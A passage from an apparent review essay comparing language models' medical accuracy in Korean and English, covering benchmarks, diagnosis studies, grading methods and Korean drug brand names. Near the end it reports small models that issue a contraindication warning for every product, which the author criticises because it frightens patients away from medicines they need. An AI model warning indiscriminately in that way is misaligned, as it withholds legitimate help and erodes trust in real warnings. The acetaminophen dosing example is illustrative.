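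| Model | Korean: right / declined / wrong (%) | English: right / declined / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.6 / 0.2 / 84.1 | 27.2 / 40.5 / 32.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5 / 1.0 / 88.5 | 14.5 / 1.6 / 83.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.3 / 0.0 / 71.7 | 27.6 / 0.1 / 72.3 |
| HCX SEED-14B | 31.6 / 6.1 / 62.3 | 8.5 / 44.9 / 46.7 |

Llama did better in English even though the questions were about Korea. Its score rose by 11.6 points, so on average at least 109 of the 938 questions must have gone from wrong to right. The model's parameters were the same in both languages, so it had those facts, or enough to guess them, but didn't produce them in Korean. Naver's HCX SEED-14B scored 23 points lower in English. Whether English brings out more of what a model knows depends on the text it learned from.

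For a patient, the "declined" and "wrong" figures may matter more than the score. In English, Llama declined to answer 40.5% of the questions. In Korean it almost never declined, and 84.1% of its answers were wrong. When asked how confident it was, it gave figures that differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 71 points in Korean and 30 in English. If that pattern held for medicine, a Korean user would get a confident, made-up answer where an English user got "I don't know". KoSimpleQA can't show whether it does hold for medicine, and the models tested are open-weight models from 2025 or earlier.

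Reasoning before answering helped the models recall some of the missing facts, mostly in each model's weaker language. Qwen3-32B gained 2.0 points in Korean and 0.4 in English, while HCX SEED-14B gained 2.4 in Korean and 6.8 in English. But in English, HCX also almost stopped declining to answer, and its wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 84.1%.

In one example from Ko and colleagues, the question asked which of Korea's first-generation new towns, five planned towns near Seoul, has low density and many houses with gardens. HCX first answered Sanbon. With reasoning, it listed all five towns, compared them and correctly chose Ilsan. Qwen3-32B lacked knowledge of the list, and its reasoning led to "Hannam New Town", which doesn't exist. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has learned, but if the model never learned the fact, reasoning only adds text before a wrong answer.

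*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that, on questions originally written in Korean, almost all the models it tested did better with the Korean text than with an English translation. These included Llama 3 models, which mostly replied in English even to Korean questions. So the Korean wording itself seems to have helped the models find the fact, whatever language they answered in. This is hard to reconcile with Llama's results on KoSimpleQA, though the two studies used different questions and different versions of Llama. A translated question can also lose clues, such as the exact spelling of a Korean name.

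### Looking inside the model

A model processes text in a series of layers, each revising the previous layer's result. Researchers can use a method called the logit lens to see which words the model would be most likely to output if it stopped at a given layer. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used it to trace how two models, LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M, recall facts such as the capital of Canada.

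In LLaMA2, the correct answer began to rise in the ranking around layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. At about layer 28, near the end, the English word fell in the ranking and the model switched to the language of the question. Many errors arose at that switch. For example, when asked in Chinese for Canada's capital, the model ranked "Ottawa" first in its middle layers but then wrote the Chinese for "Toronto".

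To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a simple formula fitted to correct answers. This raised LLaMA2's average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% and BLOOM's from 43.2% to 51.7%, which is good evidence that the switch causes some of the errors, but most of the wrong answers remained. *PolyFact* (2026) describes the same pattern in a more recent experiment, in which a model arrived at "London" in English but failed to produce the Spanish "Londres".

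The two older models' answers in Korean were among the least consistent with their answers in other languages. However, this work covers one-word facts and small models, and about 90% of LLaMA2's training text was English. A current frontier model may organise its knowledge differently.

If the same thing happens with medical facts, multiple-choice exams will miss part of it. A model that has "liver" in its middle layers can pick option 3 without producing the Korean word 간, but it needs that word to answer someone who asks about Tylenol. The gap between Korean and English could therefore be larger in written answers than in exam scores, even with the same model and the same facts.

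### Reasoning: how much of the gap is really reading?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the question is in Korean. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used this written reasoning to test the steps separately. They started the model's reasoning with a correct English translation of the question, so any improvement had to come from better understanding of the question. They also took the answer directly from the reasoning instead of the final reply, to see whether the model lost accuracy when writing up the result.

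On easier maths problems, Qwen3-4B scored 96.5% in English and 90.7% in Korean, a gap of 5.8 points. With the translation, the Korean score was 93.1%. With the answer taken from the reasoning, it was 89.6%, and with both changes 92.8%. The share due to understanding is the average gain from the translation, with and without the other change:

½ × [(93.1 − 90.7) + (92.8 − 89.6)] = 2.8 points

The same calculation for writing the answer gives slightly less than zero, which is treated as zero. The remaining 3.0 points are attributed to reasoning because the other steps don't account for them. So about half of the gap in Korean came from understanding the question.

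Kang and colleagues conclude that failures of understanding are the main cause of the gap between languages. That is true of their ten languages taken together, but the languages in which the model does poorly dominate the total. In Swahili, the translation raised the score from 29.3% to 88.0%, and failures of understanding account for 87% of the gap. Kang and colleagues note that these failures play a smaller role in well-resourced languages. The Korean split is also rough. With only 125 problems, 3.0 points is about four problems, and the "reasoning" share includes anything else that the two changes didn't fix.

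The Korean gap was smaller on harder maths problems, at 3.8 points for the middle level and 1.1 for the highest. If reasoning itself suffered badly in Korean, the gap should have grown with difficulty. This is the most direct Korean evidence on reasoning, but maths requires far fewer specialised words and facts than medicine.

### Two studies of diagnosis that seem to disagree

For medical reasoning, the best comparisons come from Portuguese and French. In *Beyond English Benchmarks*, Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) built ClinicalBr from 2,892 published Brazilian case reports, each in Portuguese and English. They asked four models to name the diagnosis, list possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis), recommend tests and plan treatment.

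All four models were better at naming the diagnosis in English, by 12.1 points for MedGemma 27B, 10.7 for the Brazilian model Sabiá-4, 8.1 for o3-mini and 7.5 for DeepSeek-R1. The English advantage mostly disappeared on the other three tasks. Souza and colleagues infer that the gap comes from retrieving knowledge, not from reasoning. The models did at least as well on diseases common in Brazil as on the whole set, although the researchers had expected those diseases to be harder.

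Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*. They wrote 180 short cases in French, translated them into English and asked five models for a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. Two doctors scored each answer out of 18. Four models scored higher in English, by 0.37 points (DeepSeek-R1) to 0.91 points (Llama 3.1 405B), and o3 showed no overall difference. Only Llama's final diagnoses were clearly worse in French. Most of the loss was in the reasoning. For example, models failed to mention other possible diagnoses or organised the argument less clearly.

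DeepSeek-R1 took part in both studies, and its results point in opposite directions:

| DeepSeek-R1 | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian cases: correct diagnosis | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Brazilian cases: score for the list of possible diagnoses (0 to 1) | 0.250 | 0.267 |
| French cases: full marks for the diagnosis | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| French cases: full marks for considering alternatives | 64.7% | 56.7% |

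The cases and the instructions explain much of this. Doctors tend to publish case reports about unusual patients, so a model may need to recall a rare disease. The French cases contained everything needed for the diagnosis, and the stronger models usually got it right in both languages, so there was little room for a gap between the two.

The two studies gave different instructions about alternative diagnoses. ClinicalBr told the models to list them, and R1 did this about equally well in both languages. The French study asked only for clinical reasoning and a diagnosis, and the models mentioned alternatives less often in French. This could reflect less thoroughness rather than weaker reasoning. It still matters to patients, who won't know to ask what else their symptoms might be.

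So the measurements are compatible, but the explanation that Souza and colleagues give goes further than their data. Naming a diagnosis takes reasoning as well as recall. For R1 and o3-mini, the correct diagnosis was among the first five candidates about 45% of the time in both languages. If they could recall it equally often, some of the Portuguese loss must have come from choosing between candidates. (The software that matched the lists may have missed some correct wordings, so this isn't conclusive either.)

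The tasks that showed no gap between languages also had the least reliable scoring. A model wrote the reference lists of diagnoses. No model scored above 0.1 out of 1 at recommending tests, and the paper contains two sets of scores for this task, one favouring Portuguese and the other mostly favouring English. With scores this low, a real gap could easily go unnoticed.

The French study has its own problems. The two doctors agreed only moderately on the total score and hardly at all on whether an answer had considered the right alternatives (a kappa of 0.12). They could also see which language they were reading. The median score for o3 was 18 out of 18 in both languages, so the test was too easy to reveal a small gap. On the 14 cases that called for a fixed sequence of yes-or-no steps, o3 scored 0.89 points lower in French, so it is too strong to conclude that o3 has no language gap.

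### The language or the strength of the model?

In both studies, the stronger models tended to lose less. The Hausa study described earlier separates the effect of the language from that of the model more clearly, because it included both small models and a frontier model. The small models did fairly well in English but failed in Hausa, while the frontier model's score fell only slightly in Hausa. This suggests that the loss depends on both the language and the strength of the model.

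The small models failed when the language changed to Hausa, so the deficit depends on the combination of a weak model and too little training data in the language. Oladimeji and colleagues attribute it to the class of model and not to Hausa, which is only partly right. The two small models with medical training did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size, perhaps because that training was in English.

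Some of the Hausa failures had little to do with medicine. MedGemma 4B timed out on most of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B answered many of them in Swahili. The comparison also includes only one frontier model, and some of its answers are missing because of service errors. But a second rater, who hadn't seen the first rater's scores, found the same wide difference between the small models and the large one.

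In Korean, too, the loss in accuracy depends on both the language and the strength of the model, and small models lost far more than the best ones on translated exam questions. The size of the loss in Hausa is a poor guide to the loss in Korean, which has far more training text. A small model is unlikely to mistake Korean for another language, though it may reply in English, as the Llama 3 models did.

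The Portuguese and French figures are harder to apply to Korean, because both languages share an alphabet and many medical terms with English. "Diagnosis" is *diagnostic* in French but 진단 in Korean. A model could therefore lose more accuracy when reading Korean than these studies suggest. The same kinds of failure do seem likely in Korean, namely missing a rare diagnosis or leaving out alternatives that the user didn't ask for. A Korean exam score doesn't measure either one, so checking for them requires a paired test with Korean cases and written answers.

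## Free-text answers to patients and clinicians

When a patient asks a question or a doctor pastes in a set of notes, the model writes an answer rather than choosing from a list of options. Its answers can therefore vary in what they mention, what they leave out and how certain they sound. Written answers are also harder to grade than exam answers, and some of the differences that researchers report between languages come from the graders rather than the models.

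### Psychiatric notes in Korean and in English

The most detailed Korean comparison is *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). It used 200 notes from first psychiatric interviews in the emergency department of Ajou University Medical Center, 50 each for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety disorder. Residents wrote the notes under the supervision of professors, who confirmed the diagnoses used as the correct answers. The model received only the description of the present illness from each note.

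The model, OpenBuddy-Mistral-7B, has open weights and 7 billion parameters, and its developers had adapted it for conversation in several languages, including Korean. It ran on a single processor without a graphics card, so a hospital could use it without sending records elsewhere. It first translated each note into English. It then used either the Korean original or its own translation to list the five most important clues to the diagnosis and choose the most likely and second most likely of the four disorders.

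Three of the researchers compared the clues with the notes and counted anything not in the note as a hallucination. The table includes a separate test on 115 psychiatry questions from the Korean doctors' exam, which the model again translated itself.

| | Korean text | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated clues | 301 of 997 (30.2%) | 134 of 1,003 (13.4%) |
| Clues relevant to the diagnosis | 341 (34.2%) | 429 (42.8%) |
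| First-ranked diagnosis right | 118 of 200 (59.0%) | 149 of 200 (74.5%) |
| Right diagnosis in the top two | 180 of 200 (90.0%) | 179 of 200 (89.5%) |
| Exam questions right | 37 of 115 (32.2%) | 53 of 115 (46.1%) |

Many of the hallucinations were plausible. The model sometimes listed poor sleep for a patient with depression whose note didn't mention sleep, or an earlier psychiatric diagnosis where the note described only persistent symptoms. Some errors in the English clues came from the translation. In one case the model mistranslated a mother as a grandmother, who then appeared among the clues. Kim and colleagues counted such errors as hallucinations too, and the English clues still had fewer than half as many hallucinations as the Korean ones.

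The equal results for the top two suggest that, with the Korean notes, the model usually included the right disorder but often ranked another one above it. The right diagnosis came second for 62 Korean notes, and bipolar disorder came first in 56 of those. Only 50 of the 200 patients had bipolar disorder, but the model ranked it first for 119 of the Korean notes, compared with 45 of the English translations. Using the Korean notes would make little difference to a psychiatrist who reads both suggestions, but software that passes on only the first would be wrong much more often than with the translations.

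The 90% is less impressive than it looks, though, because picking two of the four disorders at random would be right half the time. The Korean top two included bipolar disorder for 180 of the 200 notes, which almost guaranteed a correct result for the 50 patients who had it. With the full range of psychiatric diagnoses to choose from, the top two might well show a language gap too.

The reviewers found about two translation errors per 250 words and judged that none would change the diagnosis. The model did better in English on both the 63 notes with few errors and the 137 with more. One possible reason translation helped is that the model reasons better about English text. Another, which Kim and colleagues raise, is that translation replaced idiomatic Korean phrases with more explicit English ones. The study did not have the model rewrite each note in plainer Korean, a comparison that would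 have separated the two explanations.

The reviewers could see which language they were reading, which might have influenced how they judged the clues. It can't have influenced the exam, where the gap between the languages was 13.9 percentage points. But the model was weak in both languages, and its Korean score was not far above the 20% expected from guessing. These results are a reason for caution about small models on hospital computers, but a poor guide to how a frontier chatbot would handle the same notes.

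### Questions asked in Korean

*Information amount, accuracy, and relevance of generative artificial intelligence platforms' answers* (Lee and Park, 2023) is an older comparison that covers the kind of question students and patients ask. In December 2023, Lee and Park gave six chatbots seven learning objectives from a course on medical arthropodology, the study of insects, mites and related animals that cause or carry disease. The objectives included explaining how to treat lice and recognise scabies. Lee and Park split the answers into separate pieces of information and checked them against textbooks and other references. They found that 90.4% of the pieces were correct in English and 77.1% in Korean, so the share of errors was more than twice as high in Korean.

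GPT-4 did almost as well in Korean as in English, while the Claude model of the time did much worse in Korean and came last. The comparison is rough because it used only seven prompts, and Lee and Park, two medical students who had passed the course, marked the answers and settled the scores by discussion. Their accuracy measure also doesn't count omissions, so an answer with three correct facts about scabies and no mention of treatment would score 100%.

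*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models for Answering Cancer-Related Questions in Korean* (Chang, Jung and Kim, 2025, Yonsei Medical Journal) compared ChatGPT and Naver's CLOVA X on questions from the websites of the US National Cancer Institute and Korea's National Cancer Information Center, all asked in Korean. Three oncologists rated the overall quality of the answers and found no significant difference between the two models. CLOVA X's answers scored higher on a measure of Korean text complexity, but the models did not differ significantly when the researchers sorted the answers into easy and hard to read.

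A model that a Korean company had tailored to Korean had no clear advantage on Korean cancer questions, just as it had none on the anaesthesiology exam. The study compares two models in one language, so it can't measure the gap between Korean and English answers. A newer paper, *Korean Medical Consultation With Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), doesn't measure it either, because it tests whether looking up documents improves Korean answers.

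### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, an OpenAI test with 5,000 health conversations, scores answers against specific criteria, which leaves less to the marker's taste than an overall rating such as "good" or "poor". Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation and assigned points to each criterion, with negative points for things a good answer should avoid. A marker, usually a language model, decides which criteria the answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

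For the question about Tylenol and a cold medicine, the criteria might look like this (they are invented):

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that many combination cold medicines also contain acetaminophen | +10 |
| Tells the person to check the ingredients or ask a pharmacist | +6 |
| Asks who took the Tylenol and how much | +4 |
| States that the two are safe together, without any conditions | −8 |

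The highest possible total is 20. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 16/20, or 0.80. One that recommends asking a pharmacist but also calls the combination safe scores (6 − 8)/20, or −0.10. Unlike Lee and Park's accuracy measure, this method penalises an answer for leaving out something important.

In the 30-conversation HealthBench test mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues compared answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 in six languages. They used a different kind of grader for the English answers than for those in the other five languages.

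| Language | Marker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.436 | 0.511 |
| Korean | two experts | 0.694 | 0.716 |
| Japanese | two experts | 0.617 | 0.719 |
| French | two experts | 0.524 | 0.659 |
| Swahili | two experts | 0.681 | 0.660 |
| Yoruba | two experts | 0.540 | 0.608 |

Both models scored much higher in Korean than in English. They also scored higher in Yoruba than in English, although Yoruba was among the hardest languages for every model in the rest of the benchmark. By far the most likely explanation is that the human experts awarded points more readily than GPT-5.5 did.

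Yang and colleagues take these scores as a sign that differences between languages persist in open conversations. But even the difference between Korean and French may come from the experts, because a different pair marked each language. Having GPT-5.5 also mark all six languages would have given at least one consistent comparison. In *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored modestly lower on HealthBench in Japanese (0.446) than in English (0.479).

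### When a language model does the marking

Human markers are expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. The Georgia Tech study described earlier, in which GPT-3.5 graded its own answers, is an early example. Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023), in *Better to Ask in English*, called their method XLingEval and did not apply it to Korean. GPT-3.5 compared each of its answers with a reference answer from an expert. These are the totals for 2,070 questions from three sets:

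| GPT-3.5's answer, compared with the reference | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More comprehensive and appropriate | 1,857 | 1,651 | 1,599 | 1,124 |
| Less comprehensive and appropriate | 119 | 237 | 242 | 586 |
| Neither similar nor contradictory | 83 | 153 | 163 | 249 |
| Contradictory | 11 | 29 | 66 | 111 |

The answers that Scientific American's account calls "unacceptable" are all those outside the top row. Most of them were incomplete or irrelevant, and relatively few contradicted the reference. Contradictions were more common outside English, especially on questions about medicines. GPT-3.5 contradicted the reference on 5 of the 690 medicine questions in English and 48 in Chinese.

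Medical experts then checked a sample of 103 answers per language. They agreed with GPT-3.5's labels about 94% of the time in English and 95% in Spanish, but only 78% in Chinese and 84% in Hindi. GPT-3.5 was therefore least reliable as a marker in the two languages where its labels showed the largest losses. The team could recruit only two experts for Chinese and one for Hindi. The agreement rates may also be too high, because the experts saw GPT-3.5's label and reasoning before giving their own view. The direction of the result is still believable, since GPT-3.5 also did poorly in Korean.

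*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, shows that the problem persists. It contains 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages, but again not Korean. A language model scored the written answers from 1 to 5 on completeness, safety and three other criteria. Medical experts also scored 45 of these answers in each of three languages: Chinese, Japanese and Thai.

| | Experts' average | Model's average | Agreement (1 = perfect) |
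|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 0.11 |

The experts rated the Japanese answers about three quarters of a point higher than the model did. This fits the explanation that generous human marking raised the Korean HealthBench scores. It also complicates the main results of *HealMed*, because the disagreement is several times the average loss relative to English, which was between 0.09 and 0.27 points in the five other well-resourced languages. The comparison between languages still holds if the model scored English answers too low by the same amount, but some of the loss is an artefact if the error was larger for Japanese. The team had no expert scores for English to settle this.

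A Korean test that uses a language model to mark answers would need the same check in both Korean and English. The Japanese figures show that a model's marks can be consistent with doctors' marks in one Asian language and nearly useless in another.

### Newer models in other languages

With that reservation, the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash are reassuring. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the six better-resourced languages and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both groups. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. The eight open-weight models all did worse in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Three of them were medical models, whose averages fell by 0.50 to 1.38 points. Across all ten models, 10.3% of the English answers scored below 3, compared with 17.4% in the other better-resourced languages.

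Korean is one of the better-resourced languages, so a frontier model's written answers probably score only slightly lower in Korean than in English on this kind of measure. This is an inference from similar cases, but it agrees with the Korean exam results, where the best models scored almost as well in Korean as in English and small models did not.

How the questions were translated also affected the scores slightly. *HealMed* tested five open-weight models on machine-translated questions and on the same questions after two medical experts had revised the translations. The models scored lower on the revised questions in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset, typically by about a tenth of a point. One possible reason is that the marking model gives higher marks when the wording is literal, as in machine translation. Tests that use unrevised translations, as Yang and colleagues' benchmark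 does for most of its Korean items, may therefore slightly overstate the quality of written answers to naturally worded questions.

*Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* covers four clinical tasks, which are closer to clinical work than single questions are, in English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian, but not Korean. Performance generally fell from the languages with the most training text to those with the least. The HealthBench score fell from 0.374 to 0.318, and accuracy in diagnosing glaucoma fell from 50.7% to 32.7%. One large Qwen model declined less, and its results on the glaucoma task did not follow this order.

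In the prospective part of the study, physicians reviewed 150 records that the systems had drafted from 50 new dialogues, and edited 148 of them (98.7%). They edited drafts produced by way of Thai the most, with a modification score of 59.0%, compared with 50.7% for drafts that went through English and 51.0% for those written directly in Chinese. Even the best route therefore left roughly half of the record to edit. Not every edit corrects an error, since doctors also change style and layout, and without drafts written by people for comparison, it is hard to say how much editing is normal.

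### Do fluent answers hide errors from patients?

A doctor correcting a draft can compare it with the conversation, but a patient has only the answer and may take a warm, well-written reply as a sign of sound advice. *Asymmetry between warmth and clinical substance in multilingual consumer health AI* tested this concern by putting 21 questions from patient forums to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in English, Hebrew, French, Russian, Arabic and Thai. Two physicians per language scored the 504 answers for accuracy, safety, referral, local appropriateness and empathy, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The study did not include Korean.

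Language accounted for 27.5% of the variation in clinical quality, as measured by a combined score, but only 2.9% of the variation in empathy. The choice of chatbot accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in clinical quality. The share of catastrophic ratings ranged from 3.6% in English to 15.5% in Hebrew and Thai.

Empathy ratings also didn't help identify dangerous answers. If only one of two answers had a catastrophic safety rating, choosing the less empathetic answer would identify it 49% of the time, no better than chance.

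These results seem to conflict with the stability of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on *HealMed*. The difference may come partly from what the markers looked for. The largest differences between languages were in local appropriateness, and only 34.5% of the non-English answers to urgent questions gave the right local emergency number. A marking model with a translated reference answer is unlikely to detect such errors. The markers may also have differed in strictness. Each language had its own two physicians, so a strict pair in Thai would make the chatbots look weaker in Thai. The similar empathy scores are evidence against a general difference in strictness, but physicians who mark medical content strictly can still be lenient about tone.

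The failures were mostly omissions. No answer to the stroke question explained that time is critical, and the researchers found similar gaps in answers about carbon monoxide poisoning and a severe allergic reaction at work. None of the 120 answers they checked for key facts was confidently wrong. But a pleasant answer can still lack a vital fact, and patients find an omission harder to spot than a false statement because there is nothing to look up. Each of these questions had 24 answers, from four chatbots in six languages, so the English answers had the same gaps, and the omissions are not evidence that the language caused them.

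Some evidence suggests that patients can tell better answers from worse ones. In *Large Language Models as a Consulting Hotline for Patients With Breast Cancer*, a study in China, patients rated ChatGPT's English answers as more accurate than its Chinese ones on several questions about surgery and care after treatment. Specialists also preferred the English answers, partly because they were more complete. For example, only the English answer about breast reconstruction mentioned a method that uses a muscle from the back. However, the raters compared several versions of an answer, while someone asking at home usually sees only one. Patients may also have preferred longer or more detailed text without detecting any particular mistake.

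Readers are also more likely to miss errors when the model writes their language well. In Zulu, the graders for *HealMed* found major fluency problems in 52.7% of the answers, which would make many readers cautious. Current models write Korean well, so Korean users are less likely to get that warning. The closest Korean evidence comes from the psychiatric notes. The invented clues were often plausible for such a patient, and the reviewers identified them by checking the notes.

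The models' confidence is little help in spotting wrong answers. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* tested whether a measure of how predictable the words were to the model that produced them could flag wrong outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measure scored between 0.41 and 0.66. A direct test of whether patients notice errors in Korean would show them one answer at a time, each with a known omission or error, and record whether they noticed it and what they would do next. It would also need an English-speaking group given the same answers to show whether Korean users are at a particular disadvantage.

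## Korean drug names and the ingredients behind them

People who ask about a medicine usually know its *brand name*, the name a company sells it under. But safe doses and interactions depend on the active ingredient, so a model has to work out the *ingredient name* (or generic name), such as acetaminophen. If it links the brand to the wrong ingredient, it can give a fluent, well-reasoned answer about a different drug.

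### From the name on the box to a safe dose

In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked several models about Korean products. One question was "세레윈캡슐이랑 케톨민주 같이 복용해도 돼?" ("Can I take Celewin capsules and Ketolmin injection together?"). To answer, a model has to separate the brand names from 캡슐 (capsule) and 주 (short for injection), then link 세레윈 to celecoxib and 케톨민 to ketorolac. Both drugs can cause severe side effects in the stomach and gut, so patients shouldn't combine them.

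When the danger depends on the amount, the model also needs each product's strength and the number of doses a day, and must add up every source of the same ingredient. An early mistake carries through to the later steps. A model may describe ketorolac accurately and still miss this interaction because it fails to identify the ingredient in 케톨민.

Users don't always name every product they ask about. The person who asked about Tylenol and "a combination cold medicine" didn't name the second product, so the model has to ask which one it is.

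Even ingredients can have more than one name. Koreans and Americans call the drug in Tylenol acetaminophen, while people in Britain, Kenya and Bangladesh call it paracetamol. A model that learned a fact about the drug from a British web page has to connect "paracetamol" with 아세트아미노펜 to use that fact in a Korean answer.

### Four ways to get the ingredients wrong

If a model can't identify a brand, its reply should make that clear and request the ingredients listed on the box. *HalluLens* (2025), a test for hallucinations, includes sample replies about invented medicines. One gives general information about "Trixide-H Tablet" as if it existed. Another states that "Kiwiflam Berry Transpules" doesn't appear to be a recognised product. A third, about "Dalevo-M Granules", adds that the name might be a regional one. The third reply is the best pattern for Korean brands, because a model may have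 as little information about a real product sold only in Korea as about an invented one, and it would be wrong to tell the user that the real product doesn't exist.

A model may also link the product to the wrong ingredient. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked models about traditional Chinese medicines. HuatuoGPT2-7B, a Chinese medical model, listed ten ingredients for Xinnaojian tablets, which contain only tea leaves. When the researchers asked whether the ingredient was tea leaves, the model answered no and repeated its list.

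A model may name only one ingredient of a combination product. Another Chinese medical model, BianCang, correctly listed antelope horn as an ingredient of antelope horn capsules but left out the nine others.

Combination products are common. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) counted 27,880 brands on the market in Bangladesh, and 7,146 of them, about a quarter, combine two or more ingredients. The share in Korea may be different.

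A brand name can mean one drug in Korea and another abroad, and a model trained mostly on English text might describe the foreign one. The prompt in *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) guards against a similar mix-up by restricting the model to medicines for the nervous system, so that it doesn't return a brand of the same name from another class of drug. Names can be ambiguous even within one country. In the Bangladeshi data, 93 of 13,611 brand names covered different ingredients in different forms of the product. Neither project reports a model making this mistake, and for Korean brands the risk is plausible but undocumented.

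Doctors can't recognise every foreign brand either. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated records from clinics in Nairobi. The study materials include a list of Kenyan brands that foreign physicians might not know, some of them combinations containing paracetamol (acetaminophen). Markers of Korean answers need a similar list. A marker who doesn't know that a Korean painkiller contains acetaminophen can't notice that an answer failed to mention it, and the same problem arises when a language model does the marking.

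### A worked example with acetaminophen

Suppose someone with a bad headache takes both 게보린 (Geworin), a Korean painkiller that combines acetaminophen with other ingredients, and extended-release Tylenol, which releases acetaminophen over several hours. They ask whether the two are safe together. The amounts in this example are illustrative, so anyone taking the real products should follow the current labels.

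| | Acetaminophen per tablet | Tablets a day | Acetaminophen a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination painkiller | 300 mg | 3 | 900 mg |
| Extended-release Tylenol | 650 mg | 6 | 3,900 mg |
| **Total** | | | **4,800 mg** |

A common daily maximum for healthy adults is 4,000 mg. Each product alone stays below that, but together they exceed it by 800 mg, or 20%.

All four failures lead to the same wrong total. The model may skip 게보린 because it doesn't recognize the name, mistake it for ibuprofen, mention only one of its other ingredients, or describe a foreign product without acetaminophen. In each case it counts only the 3,900 mg from the Tylenol and puts the person just within the limit, so its advice can be dangerous even when its arithmetic is correct.

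The Tylenol alone is only 100 mg below the limit, so a single tablet of the combination painkiller would exceed it. With four Tylenol tablets a day instead of six, the total would be 2,600 + 900 = 3,500 mg, which is below the limit. A model that recognises the shared ingredient can therefore warn against taking both drugs, but to tell someone whether they have already taken too much, it also has to ask how many tablets they took.

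General advice to ask a pharmacist might still protect this person, but it gives them no particular reason to stop taking the tablets in the meantime.

### The direct test on Korean products

There is little direct evidence on Korean brand names. Bang and colleagues provide the clearest test, although they set out to evaluate a drug lookup system, not the effect of brand names. They took their facts from Korea's Drug Utilization Review, a government system that alerts doctors and pharmacists to unsafe prescriptions. Their questions imitate ones patients ask, such as "임산부가 밀타정 복용해도 돼?" ("Can a pregnant woman take Mirta tablets?").

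The test had 100 questions each on pregnancy, children and pairs of drugs. In each group, half the products or pairs were contraindicated, meaning that the patient shouldn't take them, and half were not. Random guessing would therefore score about 50%. These are the percentages that three models answered correctly without looking anything up:

| Model | Pregnancy | Children | Pairs of drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
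| GPT-4o mini | 52 | 50 | 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55 | 40 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 47 | 49 |

Most of these scores are no better than tossing a coin, but the models weren't guessing at random. Bang and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines how many of the contraindicated drugs a model caught with how many of its warnings were justified:

F1 = 2 × correct warnings / (2 × correct warnings + false warnings + missed dangers)

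For the questions about children, GPT-4o mini had an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score of 0.67, apparently because it warned against all 100 products. Doing so would produce 50 correct warnings, 50 false warnings and no missed warnings, for an F1 score of 100 / 150 = 0.67. No other combination of answers fits both figures. Llama's scores on the pregnancy questions fit the same pattern.

If the test had included only dangerous products, these models would have scored 100%. Giving the same warning about everything can frighten a pregnant woman away from a medicine she needs, even though it may look safe. People may also learn to ignore the warning.

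On the questions about children, Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than a model that always warned. Its scores imply that it warned against about 47 of the 50 acceptable products and missed about 13 of the contraindicated ones. It did better on pairs of drugs, catching roughly 42 of the 50 dangerous pairs, but it also warned against about half of the safe ones.

These results alone don't show that the models failed to recognise the brands. A model could identify an ingredient in a product without having learned Korea's rule about giving it to children. Bang and colleagues didn't ask the same questions with ingredient names, so they can't separate the two problems. When they gave GPT-4o mini matching entries from the database, its accuracy rose well above chance in all three groups. So it could understand the Korean questions and apply a rule, and its main problem was missing facts about the products.

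A test could isolate the effect of the brand name by asking each question in Korean with the brand name, in Korean with the ingredients, and in English with the ingredients. The difference between the two Korean versions would show how much the brand name lowers accuracy, and the difference between the two ingredient versions would show the language gap. Translating the brand-name question into English wouldn't be enough, because even a correctly spelled "Geworin" is probably rare in English text.

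All three models were small, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

### A similar problem in Thai

The closest evidence on chatbots that the public uses comes from Thailand. In March 2025, Pornwattanakavee and Leelakanok put 76 drug questions from Thai forums and social media to the three chatbots named in their paper's title, *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (2025). Pharmacists judged the answers best on general product information and poor on drug identification and available dosage forms. The tasks included recognising medicines made in Thailand. This fits the idea that models are more accurate about drugs in general than about local products.

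Each category had only four questions, and there was no English version for comparison, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The pharmacists also repeated some questions after 1, 7 and 14 days, and answers that had been wrong at first stayed wrong. A Korean user who checks a doubtful ingredient by asking the same chatbot again may therefore get the same wrong answer.

### Swapping the names in English

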